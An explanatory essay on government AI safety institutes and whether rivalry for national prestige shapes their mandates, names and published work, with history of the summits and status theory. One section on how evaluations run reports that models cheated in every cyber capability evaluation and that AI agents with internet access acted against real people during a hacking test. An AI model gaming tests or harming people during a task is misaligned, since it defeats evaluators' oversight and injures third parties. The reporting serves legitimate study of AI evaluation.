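# National Prestige Competition and the Mandates of Government AI Safety Institutes

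## What are government AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now run one. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of a government ministry. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Japan, Canada, France, Singapore and others also have such bodies. Several lack the word "safety" or "institute" in their names but do similar work, and many belong to an international network launched in November 2024.

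### Frontier models

The institutes deal mainly with frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The term got its official meaning at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The declaration that governments signed there, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), associates particular risks with general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, the frontier moves as the technology improves. The frontier models of 2023 are unremarkable now, so an institute that wants to stay at the frontier needs others to keep giving it new models.

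An institute's access to a model depends on how the developer releases it. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and lets customers use the model over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, so an institute can test it without the developer's consent. The strongest models are closed, but in 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. An institute that lost all special access could therefore still track progress by testing open-weight models and by using closed ones as a customer does. However, it would learn about new capabilities later and could not examine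 what closed models can do without their safeguards.

### How a test runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before public release, and for a closed model it requires the developer to give testers access.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models. Most of the work happens before the model arrives. Because a release may be days away when access begins, the team writes its methods, baselines and scoring rules in advance, along with a draft report that includes the kind of headline statements it expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers review all of this. UK AISI asks the developer for the version the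 public will get and for a "helpful only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, since a refusal hides what the model could have done. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards off, give the model extra training and talk to the company's own testers, and it wants a guarantee that the company will not log the test questions. Good testing needs all of these, but a company may grant less.

Once they have access, the evaluators tune prompts and tools to draw out the model's best performance, using tasks they keep separate from the final tests. Testing then proceeds in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If those turn up something worrying, specialists spend another week or two probing the model by hand. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of work by outside experts and sometimes for trials with human volunteers, which compare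 people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. UK AISI described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. At the end, the team scores the results, compares them with human performance or earlier models, and reports to the developer before release. The developer decides what to change. Whether to publish the findings is a separate decision.

In an invented example of an evaluation, a model must work its way through the simulated network of a small firm and copy a secret string, the "flag", from the payroll server. The job has eight steps and would take a security professional about five hours. The evaluators run it ten times because a model's behaviour varies between runs. Four attempts reach the flag, and the other six stop after five, five, four, three, three and two steps. The success rate is 40 per cent, and the model completes an average of 5.4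 steps. The previous best model never found the flag and averaged three steps. Because ten attempts is a small sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 17 to 69 per cent. Another limitation is that nobody was defending the simulated network.

In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on how Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, performed in a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to finish. In May the institute reported that a later version had finished in six of ten. That improvement alone is weak evidence of a real gain, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance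 about a quarter of the time. But in three of ten attempts, the later version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. This makes a real gain much more likely.

A score applies to one version of a model under one set of test conditions, and the conditions matter a good deal. The UK AI Security Institute's publications list for summer 2026 includes findings that a model's measured ability rises when evaluators let it use more computing power, and that cheating occurred in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. That August, the institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a hacking test. It paused its riskiest tests, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation could resume with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet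 access.

Testing a model requires judgement about which tasks to use, how much computing power to allow, which model to compare it with and what to put at the top of the report. A government that wanted to make one model look better or another look worse could partly do so by influencing those choices, without anyone falsifying a number. In 2024, UK AISI considered the science not yet mature enough for an outside test to certify that a system is safe.

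### What the institutes do

Araujo and colleagues surveyed the seven jurisdictions that had AI safety institutes in 2024 and called the British, American and Japanese institutes a "first wave". They found that the institutes had three functions (research, standards and cooperation) and that evaluation was part of all three. These categories still describe the institutes' daily work reasonably well.

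The institutes' research includes methods for overseeing AI systems and software for testing them. UK AISI gives away its testing framework, Inspect, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes now use it. The institutes' work on standards is mostly guidance. The American institute drafted guidelines on the misuse of powerful models in 2024. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) sets out the practices the British institute thinks developers most urgently need, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The two institutes also work together. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and published a joint assessment of another model, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

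The first wave of institutes was unequal from the start. In 2024, only Britain had published substantial evaluation results. The United States had detailed plans, and Japan had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would use tests built by others.

Other parts of the 2024 picture are also out of date. Araujo and colleagues treated a focus on safety as a defining trait, but two of the three founding institutes have since dropped the word from their names. They thought another wave of institutes, more interested in innovation, might come from France or developing countries, but the American institute has since added "innovation" to its own name. They also argued that narrow technical duties had kept the institutes small, quick and out of politics, which is now hard to argue of the American one. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White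 House office, according to two unnamed former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The British institute has also moved closer to the head of government, though in public. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and gave it the job of publishing proposed international standards for discussion before a G20 meeting.

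### What they cannot do

The Associated Press report compares AI testing with car safety. The American road-safety regulator crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. An AI safety institute runs the equivalent of the crash test and may publish the results, but it usually cannot license a model, order a change or keep a dangerous product off the market.

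In November 2026, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated that "AISI is not a regulator". Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including no legal power to obtain models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the company is not obliged to act.

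The institutes have voluntary access, which developers grant by agreement and may withdraw. Araujo and colleagues suggested that one reason companies grant it is that refusing might lead to stricter laws. The institute's conduct also matters. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that a company under no legal compulsion can withhold information from an institute that handles it carelessly. It therefore lists test results on unreleased models among the things that the British and American institutes should not share by default with the rest of the network.

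The developer's own government can interfere too. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri record that access resumed after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Testing by the American government is also voluntary. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the administration settled the details of its hacking tests in August 2026, an official did not immediately say what they would measure or how the results would be reported.

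Most institutes are also small. The American one had around a dozen staff and a budget of $10 million in 2024. Its budget was unchanged in November 2026, at about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

The European Union's AI Office combines the roles of regulator and safety institute. As Araujo and colleagues described it in 2024, it regulates the AI market across the Union and has enforcement powers that the first-wave institutes lack. It also has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU among the institutes. Whether other institutes should move in this direction is disputed in Britain. The parliamentary committee wants the missing powers put into law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning UK AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A law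 could partly reconcile the two positions by requiring companies to submit models for testing while leaving the power to block a release with another body.

Private evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, run many of the same tests as government institutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies choose. This overlooks the institutes' tests, although they too can test closed models before release only when a company gives them access. Unlike private evaluators, institutes have public money and a government's knowledge of security threats, some of it secret. They do not need developers as customers, but they answer to ministers, who may have their own reasons for wanting a particular result or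 for wanting their institute to be seen as the best in the world.

### What an outsider can check

The AI Security Institute describes itself on its home page as "the first state-backed organisation" dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. The parliamentary committee calls Britain "a global leader in AI security research". Claims like these are bids for prestige, which here means other states' recognition that a country ranks high in something valued. Rank is relative, so one state's gain lowers another's standing.

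Governments seldom state their motives on the record, but their institutes' names, mandates and publications are public. A government announces its institute's name and usually explains the choice. The mandate, or what the government has told the institute to do, appears in laws, ministerial statements and published missions. Publications are dated, so changes in output can be followed over time. The British institute lists close to a hundred between February 2024 and October 2026, while the American one has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. This evidence is imperfect, because a new name can cover unchanged work and a list of publications omits tests that nobody wrote up. It is still the best available evidence of how far competition between states for recognition as leaders in AI safety, in standard-setting or in AI itself has shaped what the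 institutes evaluate, publish and prioritise, and how far security fears, changes of government and the wish to attract AI companies explain the same facts.

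## How can competition for prestige be told from other motives?

Governments have long spent money on things with little military or commercial value, such as aircraft carriers that sit unused in port. Scholars of international relations attribute many of these purchases to a desire for status, and they have developed ways to test that explanation against others. These methods work less well on AI safety institutes, which cost little and have obvious practical uses.

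### Status and prestige

MacDonald and Parent (2021), in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, reviewed four books on status and found that they agree on the basics. States collectively value certain attributes, each state ranks higher or lower on them, and states near the top have different rights and responsibilities from the rest.

Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status* (2017) gives a more exact definition. Barry O'Neill summarizes it in a set of reviews of the book (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*). A state's status in a group consists of the members' beliefs about its rank on the attributes they value, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. The higher the rank, the more the others defer. Suppose ten governments each privately consider the British institute the best in the world, but each assumes that the other nine prefer the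 American one. Britain would then have little status among them, because none expects the others to follow its lead.

O'Neill thinks a ranking leaves out too much because it does not show the gaps between states. The first may be slightly ahead of the second, which may be far ahead of the third. Some scholars also distinguish prestige, meaning public recognition of admired achievements, from status, meaning rank. Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) treats the two as "often observationally equivalent", and the evidence about institutes does not depend on which word is used.

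The distinction between standing and membership does matter. MacDonald and Parent found that the agreed definition of status covers both and hides a conflict between them. A government that wants to join the group of countries with AI safety institutes needs only an institute that qualifies, which can be small and can borrow its tests. To gain high standing within the group, it needs to do something the others have not.

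The audience also matters. Røren (2023), in *The Belligerent Bear*, argues that states win status from particular "clubs", each with its own criteria. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American opinion writers came to treat it as a great power again, while the G-8 expelled it and its position in the UN Security Council stayed the same. Similarly, an institute that exposes a serious flaw in a leading American model could gain status among scientists but lose it in Washington.

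States often seek status through visible and expensive projects. In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady (2018) compares these to Veblen goods, luxuries that people want more as the price rises, even when cheaper substitutes are available. Her examples include space programmes, weapons that a country cannot maintain and foreign aid that does little for its recipients. A review from the Independent Institute objects that the book does not explain how individuals' decisions become states' purchases. The review also notes that aid donors crowd around a few recipients when they could do more good by dividing the work. AI institutes that compete for prestige might likewise all test the same few famous models.

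An AI safety institute works poorly as a Veblen good, however, because dozens of governments could afford one the size of the American institute. Early access to unreleased frontier models is scarce, but a government cannot simply buy it.

Joslyn Barnhart's *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression* (2016) finds that states are more likely to assert their status when others have called it into question. In the late nineteenth century, France and Germany expanded in Africa because their rank as great powers was in doubt, and their expansion led Italy and Britain to expand too. If governments use institutes to compete for prestige in the same way, they are likely to enlarge or relaunch them after a slight or a rival's success, and other governments are likely to respond.

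### The Apollo programme

The American Moon programme shows in unusual detail how a foreign audience can shape a mandate. *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (Musgrave and Nexon, 2018) starts with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. American officials began tracking foreign opinion of the two countries' space programmes. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and nine days later the United States Information Agency reported a general view in foreign media that the flight had increased Soviet military, political and propaganda leverage.

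President Kennedy then looked for a contest the United States could win. He asked about a laboratory in space, a crewed flight around the Moon and a robotic landing, and liked a crewed landing least. NASA advised that only the crewed landing gave a sure chance of beating the Soviet Union. The Soviets had better heavy rockets, but a project as large as a crewed landing would favour American industry and organisation.

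Shortly before Kennedy put the Moon landing plan to Congress, NASA's head, James Webb, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set out four possible reasons for a space project: scientific knowledge, civilian value, military value and national prestige. They wrote that the country was behind only on prestige. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb "I'm not that interested in space" and complained that nobody had heard of a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford that his advisers called the best in the world.

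Military and economic motives explain Apollo poorly. Apollo needed far more powerful rockets than any plausible weapon did, and the military was moving to solid fuel while NASA used liquid. Robotic missions could have produced many of the same commercial spin-offs. Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. The landings stopped in 1972, after the United States had won the race and relations with Moscow had eased. Musgrave and Nexon found no sign that disappointing military or economic returns had ended the landings.

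The government also tried to influence the audience directly. The Nixon administration sent Moon samples to 135 countries. In *The (soft) propaganda value of lunar exploration*, a review of Teasel Muir-Harmony's history of the programme, Ockert (2021) writes that the worldwide sense of community during the first landing was "no happy accident".

One way to identify competition for prestige is to ask which parts of an AI safety institute's mandate would be different if no other government were watching. Without a foreign audience, the United States would still have had a space agency that launched satellites and probes. The audience explains why NASA's overriding task became landing a crew on the Moon before the Soviet Union did. The question is harder to answer for an institute than for Apollo, because historians have access to Kennedy's memoranda and tapes, and because Apollo cost too much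 for ordinary motives to explain, while an institute does not.

### Can a state win prestige at all?

In *The Illusion of International Prestige*, Jonathan Mercer (2017) argues that states which spend heavily on prestige are wasting their money and "should not chase what they cannot catch". Policymakers do not investigate what others think of their country, but treat their own pride or shame as evidence of it. Policymakers elsewhere, meanwhile, have political and psychological reasons to explain away a rival's achievements. An American official could, for instance, attribute the British institute's success to the American companies that lend it their models. Each government therefore believes that others admire it when they do not. Mercer's evidence comes from the South African War of 1899–1902 (the Boer War).

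Mercer's argument is about whether prestige policies work. Governments could still adopt them if they don't work, and the argument would make little sense as advice if governments never did. So even if Mercer is right, the wish for prestige could have shaped an institute's mandate.

Other scholars dispute Mercer's claim that rivals discount one another. Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) finds that states that start or win conflicts gain substantial status over the next five and ten years. Renshon measures status through networks between states, and Røren doubts that such proxies reveal much about how states grant recognition. Røren instead answers Mercer with the Crimean case, using American editorials and opinion pieces from 2010 to 2019. Americans had strong reasons to deny Russia credit, so their recognition of it as a rival great power is good evidence against a general rule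 of discounting. But both replies are about war, and seizing territory is harder for rivals to explain away than a good result on a well-designed hacking test.

*Rational Illusions* (Beaumont 2025) returns to the war Mercer studied and gives a different reply: a government can benefit at home from a status that foreigners do not recognise. In the 2000s, while Britain was acquiring a new nuclear weapons system, its government called the country a "leader of nuclear disarmament". Few foreigners agreed, but the claim helped make the weapons acceptable to government supporters who opposed nuclear arms. On this account, a minister who calls the national institute the best in the world may be talking mainly to voters. The government would then be using the language of prestige, in the strict sense of recognition by other states, perhaps without seeking that recognition.

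Mercer's claim looks too strong when applied to AI safety institutes. Several national institutes use Inspect, the British testing software, and adopting another country's tools is a form of deference. But their use of it is weak evidence of admiration, because Inspect is free and they may use it simply because it works well.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that fear of losing status changes decisions. In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon gave senior political and military leaders on a Harvard course, and a matched group of other people, the chance to keep investing real money in a losing venture. Some first faced a threat to their status. The threat increased wasteful investment overall, but not by a statistically significant amount. Under threat, people with little power wasted considerably more, while the powerful were largely unaffected. An investment game is very different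 from decision-making in a ministry, but the result is a reason to look for status anxiety in weaker states as well as in the two leading AI powers.

### Copying without rivalry

Similar institutes can appear in many countries without competition. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) described three mechanisms that make organisations in the same field resemble one another. Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organisation depends. Mimetic copying happens when an organisation does not know what works and imitates one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train in the same places and carry the same ideas from job to job.

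Three pressures could lead governments to set up similar AI safety institutes even if none wished to outrank the others. A government may need an institute to take part in joint testing. Few ministers know what a state should do about frontier models, which makes the British example attractive. And the people who can evaluate such models come from a small field with shared methods. None of these pressures requires much evidence that the institutes work.

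Imitation fits Japan's early decision to use tests built by others. It cannot explain the first institutes, which had no model to copy, and it explains similarities between institutes better than changes in them. It is also hard to distinguish from a desire to belong, since a state with only that motive will copy too. Competition for prestige should produce more visible differences, such as claims to be first, largest or most trusted.

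### Four explanations and their predictions

Four other motives could explain what a government tells its institute to do. The government may want recognition from other states. It may fear what enemies, criminals or the models themselves could do. It may want AI companies to invest in the country. Or new ministers may want to break with their predecessors. The table lists what an observer would expect to see under each explanation.

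| Explanation | Timing of changes | Name | Models tested | Unflattering results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | After a slight or a rival's success, or just before governments meet | Words that other governments admire; claims to be first or leading | The most famous models, with a race to test them first; rivals' models | A would-be leader in AI hides its own industry's failures; a would-be leader in safety publishes them |
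| Security threat | After an attack, an intelligence warning or a dangerous new capability | "Security", or a dull name that attracts no notice | The most dangerous models, whoever built them | Withholds details that would help attackers, whichever country built the model |
| Attracting industry | Around investment deals and company lobbying | Drops words that suggest restriction; adds words such as "innovation" | Models that companies volunteer, on the companies' terms | Softens or delays findings about companies the government is courting, domestic or foreign |
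| Change of government | Within months of new ministers taking office, whatever happens abroad | Breaks with the predecessor's vocabulary | Little change, because staff and agreements carry over | Little change, except for findings that discredit the old policy |

The prestige row has a weakness. Prestige could explain both hiding a bad result and publishing it, so it explains neither unless an observer knows beforehand which rank the government wants. Public statements help identify that rank. Beaumont describes three kinds of language that imply a ranking: comparisons with similar states, labels such as "leader" and "laggard", and sports metaphors. The British institute's claim to be the first of its kind implies a comparison, and the parliamentary committee's description of Britain as a global leader is a label. Both present Britain as competing on safety and security, so hiding a serious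 flaw would damage the rank it claims.

Language about national standing is poor evidence of motive, as Jack Levy warns in the introduction to the roundtable on Renshon's book. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, told colleagues that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it would "take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads this as a concern with status. Levy and William Mulligan read it as fear for Russia's influence and the balance of power, and point out that Sazonov said little about status in a report to the tsar the next day. Private documents of this kind are mostly missing for AI safety institutes.

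Beaumont also points out that researchers who infer a status motive from the lack of a material one may have missed another explanation. Musgrave and Nexon address this problem by stating in advance how likely each observation would be under each explanation. An observation supports the prestige explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer considers only two motives, prestige and a security threat, and thinks them equally likely. An institute withholds a bad result about a model built at home. If it would do this six times in ten under either motive, the decision does not help the observer tell which motive is at work. The institute then publishes an equally bad result about a foreign model, in the same technical detail. If prestige would produce both decisions five times in ten and security only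 once in ten, the odds for prestige rise from even to five to one, or about 83 per cent.

Several of the most striking observations cannot separate the explanations:

- The existence of an institute fits all four, and imitation too.
- A change of name from "safety" to "security" soon after an election fits new ministers, a real threat and a wish to reassure companies. If other governments have also cooled on "safety", it fits prestige as well.
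- Testing a Chinese open-weight model fits national rivalry, but anyone can download such a model, so it also fits fear of misuse and plain convenience.
- An unpublished result may reflect secrecy, embarrassment, a company's conditions or a shortage of staff.

Comparing cases can help separate prestige from other motives. If a mandate changes with no election near, new ministers cannot be the reason. If an institute publishes a damaging report on a company while its government is asking that company to invest, the wish to attract investment did not determine that decision. Most of the frontier developers Britain courts are American, so if its institute treated them leniently, the wish for investment would be a better explanation than pride in British AI. In the United States, the leading companies are both national champions and major investors, so the same leniency could reflect either motive.

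One motive can also serve another. A reputation for good testing may attract companies, and a government may want prestige so that others will adopt its security standards. Kennedy's budget office grouped NASA's spending with the military and diplomatic budgets because the administration saw prestige as part of winning the Cold War.

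## Why did so many states found an institute?

Between October 2023 and November 2025, nine countries and the European Union each announced a body to test advanced AI or coordinate such testing. Most built on existing organisations. Britain turned a taskforce into an institute, Japan put its institute inside an existing technology agency, and Singapore gave a new title to a research centre it had set up in 2022.

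| Jurisdiction | Announced | Host | First budget | New or relabelled | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26 October 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million, inherited from a taskforce | Relabelled taskforce | Launched 2 November 2023; renamed in 2025; still in the same ministry |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | Commerce Department | $10 million for 2024–25 | New, inside the national standards agency (NIST) | Renamed in 2025 and 2026 |
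| Japan | 21 December 2023 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | New unit in an existing agency | Launched 14 February 2024; twelve ministries and agencies taking part by August 2025 |
| European Union | 24 January 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million | New office in an existing department | Also a regulator |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | Innovation ministry | C$50 million | New | Opened November 2024 |
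| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | Science ministry | Unclear | New unit in an existing research institute | Opened November 2024 |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | About $37 million, granted in 2022 | Relabelled Digital Trust Centre | Founding member of the Network |
| India | 30 January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry | Unclear | Hub linking existing institutions | Not a founding member of the Network |
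| France | 31 January 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Unclear | Groups existing bodies; no new legal entity | Built on an evaluation centre of 2024 |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | Industry ministry | A$29.9 million | New | Opening planned for early 2026 |

The budget figures for the first five jurisdictions and Singapore come mainly from Araujo and colleagues. Their figure for Britain, £100 million until 2030, looks too low. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the £100 million as only the taskforce's initial funding. Ministers also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

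### The week of the Bletchley Park summit

Britain was testing models before it had an institute or a summit. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its three jobs were to work on safety, find new uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that when the taskforce became an institute, only the safety work moved to the new body and the rest stayed in the ministry.

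Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) first warned of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and, in the least likely case, a loss of human control. The government had published an analysis of AI risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak then said that Britain would have "the world's first AI Safety Institute" and was spending more on AI safety than any other country. Finally, he said that making Britain a global leader in safe AI would bring jobs and investment.

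Three of the four explanations therefore appear in one speech: security, prestige and investment. The speech's spending claim is its weakest part, because it included the whole £100 million as safety funding when only one of the taskforce's three jobs was safety.

Britain also had a reason to compete on safety. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), the British AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment the year before, less than a tenth of the American figure. Britain could not win a contest to build the most powerful models. Kennedy had picked the Moon landing because it favoured American industry, and testing other countries' models similarly favoured Britain, since the leading companies had already promised the taskforce access.

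The summit's success was uncertain. On the day of Sunak's speech, the Institute for Government (2023) described a turbulent run-up in which critics objected to the short guest list and the focus on hypothetical dangers. Vice President Kamala Harris had confirmed only that day that she would come, and the European Commission's president still hadn't.

The United States then made its own announcements. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most advanced models to tell the government about their safety tests. On 1 November, as the summit opened, Vice President Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) listed an American AI Safety Institute first among actions meant to "demonstrate U.S. leadership on AI". It also described Britain's institute as "planned",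 because Britain did not formally launch it until the next day.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the same institute at Bletchley Park. In her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), she welcomed the British institute, promised a formal partnership with it and called for global solutions "even as nations compete vigorously".

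Harris also disputed the scope of AI safety, arguing that governments should address the "full spectrum" of threats because losing access to health care or going to prison over a facial-recognition error would feel existential to the person affected (The National, 2023). The American institute's initial remit accordingly included work on labelling AI-made content and on discrimination by algorithms. Rivalry with Britain explains that breadth poorly, because the executive order had already set many of the same priorities for domestic reasons, and Sunak's list of risks for the British institute to study also included bias and misinformation.

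Commentators saw rivalry at once. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive, because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. Vice President Harris had spoken away from the summit to get more press attention, and her team was pleased with the result. The next day, Harris said that America's "bold action" should be "inspiring and instructive to other nations", according to *Harris and Sunak due to discuss cutting-edge AI risks at UK summit* (2023), an Associated Press report in Newsday. Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, thought Biden's order had given people more to study than the summit did.

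Officials denied any tension. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed London of its plans months earlier and that the two governments had meant the announcements to coincide. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development". Both governments had an interest in denying tension, so these statements do not prove there was none. But if the official was right about the notice, the American institute was not a hurried answer to Sunak's speech, and Britain knew it would be first by only about a week. Britain may have announced early to make sure it was first, though no public document confirms this.

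Rivalry probably affected how the United States announced its institute (the dates, the venue for Harris's speech, the wording about leadership) more than the decision to create one. The institute received only $10 million, and a government determined to beat Britain at AI testing would very likely have given it more.

The British launch on 2 November is better evidence of a wish for recognition. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes praise from five foreign governments and seven AI companies, though some of it is faint, such as Germany's "interestedly taking notice". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, called the support "an important validation" of its work, and validation by foreign governments is close to what prestige means.

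Still, the foreign praise appeared in a British press release, where voters could read it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Nover that Sunak was far behind in the polls, had to call an election by January 2025 and needed the summit "to project success at home". That fits Beaumont's argument that governments can aim claims of international status mainly at their own citizens.

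### The institutes that came later

Japan moved next. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reports that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told an expert council that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Japan needed an organisation to study testing methods and create standards. Early plans included accrediting AI companies, but that task was not among the provisional duties when the institute launched on 14 February 2024. METI, the economy ministry, listed only three in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024): studying standards, studying testing methods and working with similar institutes abroad, such as the British and American ones.

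The Japanese ministry gave "growing international interests" in AI safety as its reason for launching the institute. It did not mention a particular threat or claim that Japan led the field. This looks like the imitation DiMaggio and Powell described, together with a wish to take part in joint work. Japan had less need than Britain to prove itself, because it had led the G7's talks on AI rules, the Hiroshima Process, earlier in 2023.

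The EU's AI Office has a different origin. The EU had been working on its AI law since 2021 and needed an office to enforce it, so it would probably have created one even without the Bletchley summit. The summit may still have influenced the office's safety unit and its decision to act as an institute abroad.

The economic motive was prominent in Canada. The government announced C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, in a speech about securing the country's AI advantage. It agreed a partnership with Britain on 20 May, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul. During that summit, South Korea said it would found an institute and Singapore relabelled its Digital Trust Centre as one.

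The Seoul summit also gave governments a practical reason to have an institute. Several governments, led by the United States, agreed there to set up a global AI safety network, according to a WHRO (2024) radio interview with Raimondo. Members turned out not to need an institute, though having one would have been an obvious way to join. The network's mission statement of November 2024 described its ten members as institutes and "government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya and Australia joined without a dedicated institute, and Australia did not announce one for another year. Wanting to join can explain why a government named somebody to attend, but it does not fully explain why it founded an institute.

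### From safety to action and impact

The summits continued, but their subject changed. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the potentially "catastrophic" risks of frontier models. The second meeting dropped "Safety" from its name and became the AI Seoul Summit. Its declaration in May 2024 called for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, which made safety one of three aims.

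France called the third meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Araujo and colleagues had already taken the new name as a sign that France cared more about innovation. The closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, covered access to the technology, its effect on work and its energy use. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused.

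The two governments that had founded the first institutes gave different reasons. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that his speech was about AI's opportunities, not AI safety. The American institute did not take part in the meeting, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reports that it "was left out."

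The best explanation for the American refusal, which came three weeks after President Trump took office, is the change of government. Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. Britain may have rejected the statement because it wanted to lead on AI security and the statement contained little about it, or it may have followed Washington because it wanted American investment and goodwill. The prime minister's office denied following the American lead, but the decision is consistent with either motive.

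India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with the benefits of AI for poorer countries as a main theme. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which was easy to accept because it relied on voluntary cooperation.

The next summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second puts safety back on the programme. President Guy Parmelin also wants the meeting to deal with international law. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers do not control AI governance. The United Arab Emirates will host the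 2028 summit.

Switzerland has been unusually open about what a host gains. When it proposed the summit in June 2025, the Swiss government said that hosting would let the country shape the debate and reinforce its position as a research and innovation hub. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million, less than the American institute's annual budget. A government that wanted only to be noticed could do so faster and for less money by hosting a summit than by setting up a testing laboratory.

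Having an institute does not commit a government to shared rules. Japan was the third country to announce one. In November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer cooperation at an international AI safety meeting in France but did not sign the final document, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026).

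### What the timing shows

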